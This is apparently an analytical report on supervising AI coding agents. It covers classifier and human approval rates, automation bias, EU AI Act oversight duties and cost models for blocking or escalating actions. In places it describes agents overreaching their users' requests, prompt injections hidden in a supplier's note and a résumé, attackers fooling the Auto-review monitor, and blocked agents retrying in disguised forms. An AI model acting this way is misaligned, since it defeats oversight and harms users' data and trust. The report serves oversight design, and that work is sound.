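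Claude Code's second refusal limit counts refusals over the whole session, so even a well-behaved agent will eventually reach twenty if it works long enough. Codex's second limit is ten refusals in the last 50 reviews. Reaching it is a better sign that something has gone wrong, because occasional errors would be very unlikely to cause that many refusals so close together. When Codex reaches a limit, it ends the current turn. A user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse it.

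The published error rates are hard to compare. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals rather than false positives, because users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases of overreach. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of real cases but only 5.7% of invented data leaks, so invented cases may be easier to catch.

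Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review provides no guarantees. People and automated attackers have misled it into approving commands, and an agent that deliberately hid its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. An agent could also do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Auto mode has a similar gap for project edits, and in Ji and colleagues' test, agents made edits that went unchecked even though they weren't trying to hide anything.

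## Asking a person to approve each command

Before auto mode, Claude Code escalated most commands to its user, and many other agents still work this way. This method relies on the user noticing dangerous commands. In a large study Anthropic published in August 2026, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts as it worked. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text was different.

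The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

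A backup reviewer is most useful for the cases that the main check misses, but the testers did especially badly on those. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore overstates the value of a human backup.

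Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read. Fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

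Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused ordinary commands in this study, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error. The classifier's earlier false positive rate of 0.4% on real actions suggests it wasn't refusing everything, but that figure came from an older version and different work.

### How much the study proves

The testers did not own the code and had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Each of them also encountered a dangerous command within a single session, while a developer might go weeks without encountering one.

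The study also left out the main advantage of asking users, which is that they know what they wanted. Only the user can say whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so recognising them took attention and some technical knowledge but hardly any knowledge of the user's wishes. The results might have been closer for commands that were dangerous only because the user hadn't meant them.

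Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic hasn't listed the dangerous commands, and a different selection could have produced a different gap. Still, the selection would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap of 75 percentage points if there were no real difference.

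Nobody measured careful review by experts, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of what it might achieve. In the study, 36 programmers built small features with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). The six beginners fixed 17% of theirs, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

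Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but 10.8 minutes is still far longer than people spend on a permission prompt. An expert who takes several minutes over one important change may well do much better than 13.6%. However, the experiment tested code rather than commands, and even the advanced group missed more than 40% of the defects.

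The programmers usually didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

### Other experiments on approval

Independent experiments have found better results than Anthropic's, under conditions that made the job easier.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went further than the user had asked. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

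It isn't always clear whether an approval was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for that, and some of them may have liked the idea. If we leave out the phone call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

A second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that an AI model escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The model let the other eight actions run. Although these participants had fewer prompts to answer and most of the prompts deserved a refusal, they blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

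The same figures allow a rough comparison between escalating and blocking. If the model had refused all ten actions, it would have stopped all of the overreach, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Asking let 96.9% of the necessary work go ahead, but also nearly half of the overreach. One scripted day can't settle which is better, but the people it asked approved much of the harm that the model had already found.

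Yan's remaining 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Setting rules postponed most of their decisions but didn't make them stricter.

Whether a user catches a harmful command can depend heavily on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only the request cannot tell that it breaks their instruction.

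Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the prompt showed. Twenty volunteers saw each version.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
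| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but the interval for that step runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. The better prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes of a working day.

Software has to trace where each file came from and compare the result with the user's instructions to state the combined effect. Software that can do this can often make the decision too. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When they let it block actions directly, the share of violations that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

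People probably did better in these two experiments than in Anthropic's because deciding on requests was their whole job, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding. Bad requests were also common, at seven in 18 for Yan and one in two for Hossain and colleagues, which gave people a reason to keep looking for them. In ordinary use, nearly every request is fine.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Unlike fatigue, which builds up over many prompts, it can affect a person's response to the first one. It may therefore explain some of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved early on, although a tester who didn't understand shell commands would have made the same mistake.

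In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how people work with an agent that an attacker has secretly taken over. Their 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of résumés, one of which contained a hidden note that swayed the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that once people have delegated a task, they shift from asking whether the result is safe to asking whether it is finished.

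Expertise did not reliably protect participants. Technical specialists often did worse than others, apparently because they judged the agent by its process and paid less attention to what it had produced. Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. Approval prompts could have the same effect if users assume that an agent that asks permission is careful in general.

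More detail can also make people confident without making them right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a redesigned display of an agent's steps that raised users' confidence, especially when those users were wrong. One suspected cause was a column of green ticks beside requirements the system had wrongly marked as met.

Some oversight experiments have had better results. Hossain and colleagues cite one in which supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages, though it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

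### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, as are the override rates of hospital warnings. The commands Anthropic planted are much better evidence, because the right answer to each was known.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of 107 practitioners said they read approval requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

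People who check code carefully don't necessarily check commands carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code isn't enough because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

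Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

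Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands.

One likely reason is that a plan is about things the user knows. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user can spot the first three problems in a plan without knowing what each command does.

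Users also review plans less often than commands, and usually before the agent has done much, so rejecting a plan wastes little work. Rejecting a command interrupts a task already under way, and the user is often busy with something else when asked.

Many of the rejections in that 39% probably meant "use a different library" or "leave the tests alone", so the figure doesn't measure how often users found something dangerous in a plan. No one has planted dangerous steps in plans and counted how many users noticed. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by He and colleagues in which users easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan looked plausible but contained subtle errors.

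Approving a plan can't replace checking commands either. A plan to "remove unused branches" doesn't list the branches, and the agent may depart from the plan when something fails. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of the developers who had intervened because of changes they hadn't requested wanted the agent to check in when it left the plan, compared with 34% of the rest. Checking in at that point seems a sensible use of the user's attention, because the agent asks only when it is about to do something the user hasn't considered.

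### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

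This is a useful complement to the testers' study because the work was real, but Anthropic didn't assign users to either group. Auto mode was still optional, and some people choose to approve commands by hand when the work is risky, as the Gusto engineer does for live infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval were safer for any given task.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged the two groups at different rates. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. The published shares would then imply about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would have more. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates. However, auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more opportunities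 for harm and makes its lower share more impressive.

The real sessions are consistent with the experiment, but on their own they wouldn't be enough to show that auto mode is safer.

### Amazon's argument against approving everything

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has similarly argued that human approval of agents' actions fails quickly because people stop paying attention, according to the technology news site The Next Web. One of his reasons was the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far.

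Amazon's cloud division, AWS, likewise warns customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends asking only where a person's judgment is likely to change the outcome, and showing that person the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences. If nobody answers in time, the system should send the request to someone else or should normally block the action.

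A companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk actions that are easy to undo run automatically, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS also recommends that fixed rules, not a language model alone, decide each action's tier, because an attacker's text might cause a model that reads it to classify the action as safe.

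Asking people to approve fewer commands can stop more dangerous ones. Suppose people refuse 5% of dangerous commands when they see every command and 17% when they see only a few, as in Anthropic's study. If a filter shows them only a few commands but includes 90% of the dangerous ones, they will stop about 15% of all dangerous commands, three times as many as without the filter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this more generally, using a model of reviewers who tire. But 15% is still a poor result, and Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18.

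AWS sells tools for building these approval systems, so it has a commercial interest in its advice. Amazon also still uses human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents, some of which caused it to lose orders. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools. These reviews don't contradict AWS's advice, because a senior engineer examining a finished change has more time, skill and context than a user clicking through prompts.

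### What a person can still contribute

The best reason to ask users is that they know what they want. A sentence from the user can settle whether they agreed to an action, which the classifier got wrong in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. But the question has to state what the command would do, as in "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server?" If the prompt shows only the command, the user has to work that out.

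People can also be held accountable. If an agent deletes a customer's records, someone has to explain why and put it right, and a classifier can't do either. AWS recommends recording who approved each action and when, but that record doesn't show whether the approver understood the request. If a company knows that its reviewers catch about one dangerous command in seven, it can't fairly put all the blame on a reviewer who approves one.

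*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy states, so the company should measure how well its reviewers work. One method is to plant incorrect proposals among the real ones and block them before they take effect, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases from six people are too few to rely on, but if the effect is real, planting errors only occasionally wouldn't be enough to keep reviewers alert.

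*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. It suggests moving people between tasks with and without AI, and watching for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less often.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, as the Act defines them, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

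The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

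Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action in advance. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company could comply with monitoring and a reliable way to stop the system, if these provide effective oversight.

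Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 because ordinary software development isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Screening job applicants is on the list, as are many uses in education, credit scoring and policing.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that year delayed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amendment didn't change what the human-oversight duties require for the listed uses.

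An approval prompt lets a person stop an action, which covers part of Article 14, but it does little to help them understand the system or notice when something is wrong. If a company's reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, the company would have trouble calling their oversight effective, however many approvals it had on file.

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more. Knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing about one's own bias, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives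 little reason to expect much from training people about the bias.

The Act doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and their delay was one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

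## Choosing between the responses: a comparison of costs

The hospital and software cases differ in several ways that affect which response works best, including whether anyone could undo the result and who could see what the check had done.

| Case | Could someone undo the result? | Who knew the purpose | Who saw the response | How exceptions worked | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop on a dangerous drug pair, Philadelphia | Not once the patient had taken the drugs | Clinician | Clinician | Phone call to a pharmacist | Clinicians dropped 57% of orders, against 14% with the usual phone calls | Four patients got a drug late or not at all |
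| Hard stop on duplicate tests, Cleveland | No, but a spare test did little harm | Clinician | Clinician | Phone call; the laboratory granted all 414 requests | The block prevented 92% of duplicates | Doctors' time on the phone |
| Drug warnings that clinicians can dismiss | Not once the patient had taken the drug | Clinician | Clinician | A click | Better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies | Clinicians dismissed 46% to 96% of warnings |
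| Drug swaps, North Carolina | Yes, if someone remembered at discharge | Doctor | Doctor, when ordering | Staff restored the original by hand | Less work at admission | About one swap in five ended in an error |
| Switch to generic drugs, Pennsylvania | Yes | Doctor | Doctor | A tick in a box | Generics rose from 75% to 98% | Perhaps some unwanted switches |
| Gene names turned into dates, Excel | Only if the file held another identifier | Scientist | Nobody | Hardly any until 2023 | Less typing for people entering dates | Errors in 20% to 31% of papers checked |
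| Commands refused and returned, Claude Code | Often not | User | Agent, and the user if watching | The agent tries another way, or the user approves a retry | The classifier caught 83% of real overreach | It refused 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Commands escalated, Claude Code | Often not | User | User | The user decides | Testers refused 14% of dangerous commands | Constant interruptions |

The clearest successes are the block on duplicate tests and the switch to generics. In Cleveland, nearly every blocked order was unnecessary, and in Pennsylvania the replacement did the same job as the original. Neither intervention depended much on anyone staying alert. But the cases differ in so many ways that the table can't show which difference mattered most. A simple cost model lets us change one thing at a time.

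### The expected cost of each response

Suppose a check flags an action that has probability $p$ of being harmful. For a typical flag, $p$ is the check's positive predictive value. A harmful action causes harm $H$ if it runs, and refusing a valid action causes a loss $V$.

An edit can fail in two ways. Let $r$ be the share of harmful actions that are still harmful after the edit, $c$ the share of valid actions that the edit spoils, and $K$ the cost of each spoiled action. An escalation always costs $d$ in review time and delay. The reviewer catches a share $h$ of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the valid ones. The expected costs are then

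$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{allow} &= pH\\
\text{block} &= (1-p)V\\
\text{edit} &= p\,r\,H + (1-p)\,c\,K\\
\text{escalate} &= d + p(1-h)H + (1-p)\,f\,V.
\end{aligned}
$$

This example uses invented values of $H=1000$, $V=10$, $K=50$, $r=0.2$, $c=0.1$, $d=2$ and $f=0.03$. Some resemble real figures. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all commands. Perhaps 9% of the North Carolina drug swaps caused an error. The harm, $H$, is 100 times $V$, the cost of refusing valid work, which might be about right if the harm is a deleted database and the refusal delays a task.

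| Response | Cost when 1% of flagged actions are harmful | Cost when 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 300 |
| Block | 9.9 | 7 |
| Edit | 6.95 | 63.5 |
| Escalate to a careful reviewer ($h=0.9$) | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| Escalate to a reviewer like Anthropic's testers ($h=0.136$) | 10.9 | 261.4 |

At a risk of 1%, asking a careful reviewer has by far the lowest cost, at 3.3. This is made up of 2 for the review, 1 for the harmful actions that the reviewer misses and 0.3 for the valid actions that the reviewer refuses.

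If the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers, escalating flagged actions costs more than letting them all run. Per flagged action, the review and the wrong refusals cost 2.3, while the harm prevented is worth only 1.36.

At a risk of 30%, blocking has by far the lowest cost. Even the careful reviewer lets through a tenth of the harmful actions, and those alone cost 30.

The figure of 6.95 for editing assumes that someone notices a spoiled action fairly soon. If a silent edit delays the discovery and $K$ rises to 200, editing at a risk of 1% costs 21.8, more than twice as much as doing nothing. The edit is as accurate as before, so the extra cost comes entirely from the time people spend building on a result they wrongly believe is correct, as geneticists did with Excel's dates.

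### Which response is cheapest at which risk

With the same values, it is possible to work out the cheapest response at every level of risk.

| Situation | Allow | Use the middle option | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer available | Below 0.26% | Escalate from 0.26% to 7.0% | Above 7.0% |
| Only an inattentive reviewer; edits disclosed | Below 0.62% | Edit from 0.62% to 2.4% | Above 2.4% |
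| Only an inattentive reviewer; edits silent | Below 0.99% | None | Above 0.99% |

Asking the inattentive reviewer never has the lowest expected loss. With these values, the reviewer would have to catch at least 23% of harmful actions for escalation to be better than both allowing and blocking at even one level of risk. Anthropic's testers were below that threshold even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts and caught about 17%.

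These limits apply to the risk of a flagged action, which is usually much higher than the risk of an average one. At the 7.3% that Park and colleagues found for drug warnings in Seoul, blocking the action costs almost the same as asking a careful reviewer.

In the earlier auto mode example, with 10 harmful actions in 10,000, about one refusal in six would be correct. At that risk, blocking costs 8.3, asking a careful reviewer costs about 19 and asking an inattentive one about 146. This supports Anthropic's decision to refuse flagged commands instead of asking a person about them. Human review is more useful when the classifier is unsure about an action.

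Careful manual approval may still be better than auto mode, because the formulas cover only flagged actions. A person who carefully approves every action also examines the ones the classifier would have missed.

### What changes the values

For a returned block, $V$ can be as small as the cost of one retry. At a risk of 1%, blocking has a lower cost than asking a careful reviewer when $V$ is below about 3.1. But if the agent silently skips the step, $V$ could be far higher than 10.

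In Philadelphia, $V$ was large for the patients who needed both drugs. Suppose that withholding a necessary drug is as bad as allowing a dangerous combination, so $V$ and $H$ are both 1000, and that 30% of the flagged orders are harmful. The average cost per order would be 700 for a final block, 300 for allowing everything, and 53 for sending every order to a careful pharmacist.

But the Philadelphia software relied on clinicians to contact the pharmacist. If 40% of valid orders never reached the pharmacist, $f$ would be 0.4 and the cost would rise to 312, slightly more than the cost of allowing everything. No one knows the real share. The calculation probably overstates the cost, because it treats every delay as if the patient never got the drug. Still, it shows that a careful reviewer is of little use if valid requests don't reach them.

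We can put Cleveland's figures into the formulas in dollars. The block stopped about 28 orders for every exception that clinicians requested, and Procop and colleagues estimated the saving at $16.08 per alert. If only the requested exceptions were valid, the block was worthwhile as long as blocking each valid order cost less than about $450 in phone calls and delay. A few minutes of a doctor's time costs far less than that. Some clinicians with valid orders may have given up without calling, but the result would reverse only if a great many did, or if a few patients were seriously harmed.

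Editing becomes attractive when the user has stated the purpose exactly. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action. An edit could have replaced that role with the read-only one the user had asked for. For edits like this, $r$ might be 0.02 and $c$ 0.01. Editing would then cost 0.7 at a 1% risk and 6.4 at a 30% risk, less than any other response in either case.

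The formulas may even understate the advantage of editing. They treat blocking a harmful action as a complete success, even though the person who asked for billing access still doesn't have it. A good edit also completes the task. For "clean up old branches", by contrast, the check would have to guess what the user wanted, so $r$ and $c$ would both be higher.

### Chow's rule

Researchers in pattern recognition, which includes sorting images into categories, have studied a similar choice. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a system that can either classify something or decline to decide. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the system should decline when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of declining. Chow called this rejection, but it corresponds to escalation because the system leaves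 the case open rather than refusing an action.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule for when a system choosing between two categories should decline to guess. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and declining costs 0.2. If the chance that an item belongs to the first category is above 80%, guessing that category costs less than 0.2 on average, so the system should guess it. If the chance is below 20%, it should guess the other category. Between 20% and 80%, it should decline.

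For an agent's actions, the two mistakes have very different costs. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, escalation costs only $d$, so it is cheaper than both allowing and blocking when

$$\frac{d}{H} < p < 1-\frac{d}{V}.$$

With the invented values and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the check should ask the reviewer whenever the risk is between 0.2% and 80%. If the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and refuses 3% of valid ones, the upper limit drops from 80% to 7%. It drops this far even with a very good reviewer because harm counts as 100 times worse than a wrong refusal, so a few missed harmful actions outweigh all the valid actions that the reviewer saves from being blocked.

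*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system using Chow's rule doesn't need to know the exact probability, only which side of each limit it falls on. When the limit is 80%, cases at 88% and 96% get the same treatment. A check could therefore be quite imprecise about most actions as long as it was accurate near the limits.

The risk limit between allowing and escalating an action is difficult to apply to agents because it can be a fraction of 1%. A check that estimated a 1% risk as 0.1% would allow actions that it should escalate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate limit for each category and reports better results on remote-sensing images. An oversight system could set different limits for deletions, payments and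 messages, since its estimates are unlikely to be equally accurate for all three.

### Reviewers with a queue

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to declining to decide, but in practice the cost of asking a person depends on what else that person has to do. Research on learning to defer covers how an AI system can learn which cases to hand to a human expert, and some recent work accounts for the expert's limited time.

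Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, consider a language model that answers a stream of questions. Each answer comes with a confidence level, which might depend on how many of several attempts produced the same answer. The system can release the answer or queue the question for expert review. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each expert review, and each round a question waits.

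The best policy is to send a question to the experts when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of a review. This cost includes the delay the question causes for later ones, so it depends on the length of the queue. Suppose each waiting question costs 1 per round and the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one question each round. By the paper's formula for clearing a queue, adding a question costs 2 if the queue is empty and 22 if ten others are ahead of it.

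If this waiting cost were the whole of $d$, the careful reviewer would quickly stop being the best choice for flagged actions with a 1% risk. With two questions waiting, $d$ would be 6, and a disclosed edit would have a lower cost than asking. With four waiting, blocking would too. The best response to the same command could therefore be to ask in the morning and to block in the afternoon, which users might find confusing.

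In a test with medical exam questions, taking account of the queue substantially reduced the cost when the experts fell behind, but made no difference when they finished each question before the next arrived. The theory assumes that the experts are always right, which is far from what Anthropic found when it tested approval prompts.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with learning from reviews: their system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of answer, it stops sending those answers for review and so never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate and requests reviews more often until it has enough evidence. A permission system that stopped requesting approval for a type of command could have the same problem, especially if the damage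 was hard to notice.

### Reviewers who tire

A queue delays the reviewer's later decisions, and fatigue can also make them worse. The formula for escalation treats $h$ as fixed, so it omits any effect that one question has on the reviewer's attention to the next.

Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate of that effect. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the whole decline and each prompt contributed equally, each one lowered the rate by about 0.24 points. Suppose an agent asks one extra question before 50 others, and 1% of those are about harmful actions. The additional harm that gets through is worth

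$$50 \times 0.01 \times 0.0024 \times 1000 = 1.2.$$

The real cost of asking the extra question is therefore 3.2 instead of 2. If the question were about a routine command that was almost certainly safe, nothing would offset that cost.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after judging many actions. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. When the check escalated all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated only the 64% that it rated riskiest, which was the best share for this reviewer, 42% got through. The best share rose to 72% when the reviewer's reliability didn't start to fall until after 50 actions.

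These percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers, because the simulation assumes a pattern of fatigue and the test set is mostly difficult cases. The simulation does show that escalating fewer actions can be safer, even when the check is poor at choosing which ones to escalate.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to account for fatigue when dividing work between an AI model and a person. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls as they handle more cases. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and eventually falls towards 50%. The system uses the number of cases the person has already handled and must keep their workload within set limits. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the person the same share of the work.

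The system may send a hard case to the person early on but give an equally hard case to the AI model later, when the person is tired. Similarly, an oversight system for an agent might ask the user about a doubtful command early in a session but block a similar one after the user has answered 50 prompts. The simulated person doesn't recover until the next session, so the method can't show whether a short break would work just as well.

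The hospital evidence doesn't fully fit these fatigue curves. In the New York study by Ancker and colleagues, the number of reminders per visit mattered but the number of patients did not. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. If the number of questions per task matters more than the daily total, spreading questions over several tasks could help more than a daily limit. No one seems to have tested this with people who approve agents' actions.

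### Several agents that share one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. Even if each agent asks a reasonable number of questions, together they could ask far more than the person can answer well.

*When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The agents ask for missing details rather than approval, but both kinds of request use the same person's attention.

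Searching first can avoid an interruption, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is. By the paper's formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

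An agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask a person earlier than an agent with none, because the busy agent can keep working while it waits and so loses little time. It can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it before the person responds.

The paper proves that no rule based only on each agent's own situation can always be best. An agent's question delays the others, so the system has to consider all the waiting questions together. Wang and colleagues propose a method that calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and uses these figures to put a value on the person's attention. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

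The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for delay but not for loss of attention. Adding fatigue would presumably increase the penalty for each question further. Some companies already make a simpler adjustment. According to Wang and colleagues, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate when few staff are available.

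### Refused agents try again

The formula for a block assumes that the harmful action never runs. But an agent may try again in a different form, and the check may miss the new version. If a share $g$ of blocked harmful actions eventually gets through, the cost of blocking becomes

$$(1-p)V + p\,g\,H.$$

At a risk of 30%, a $g$ of 5% raises the cost of blocking from 7 to 22. If $g$ exceeds about 8%, asking a careful reviewer has a lower cost than blocking.

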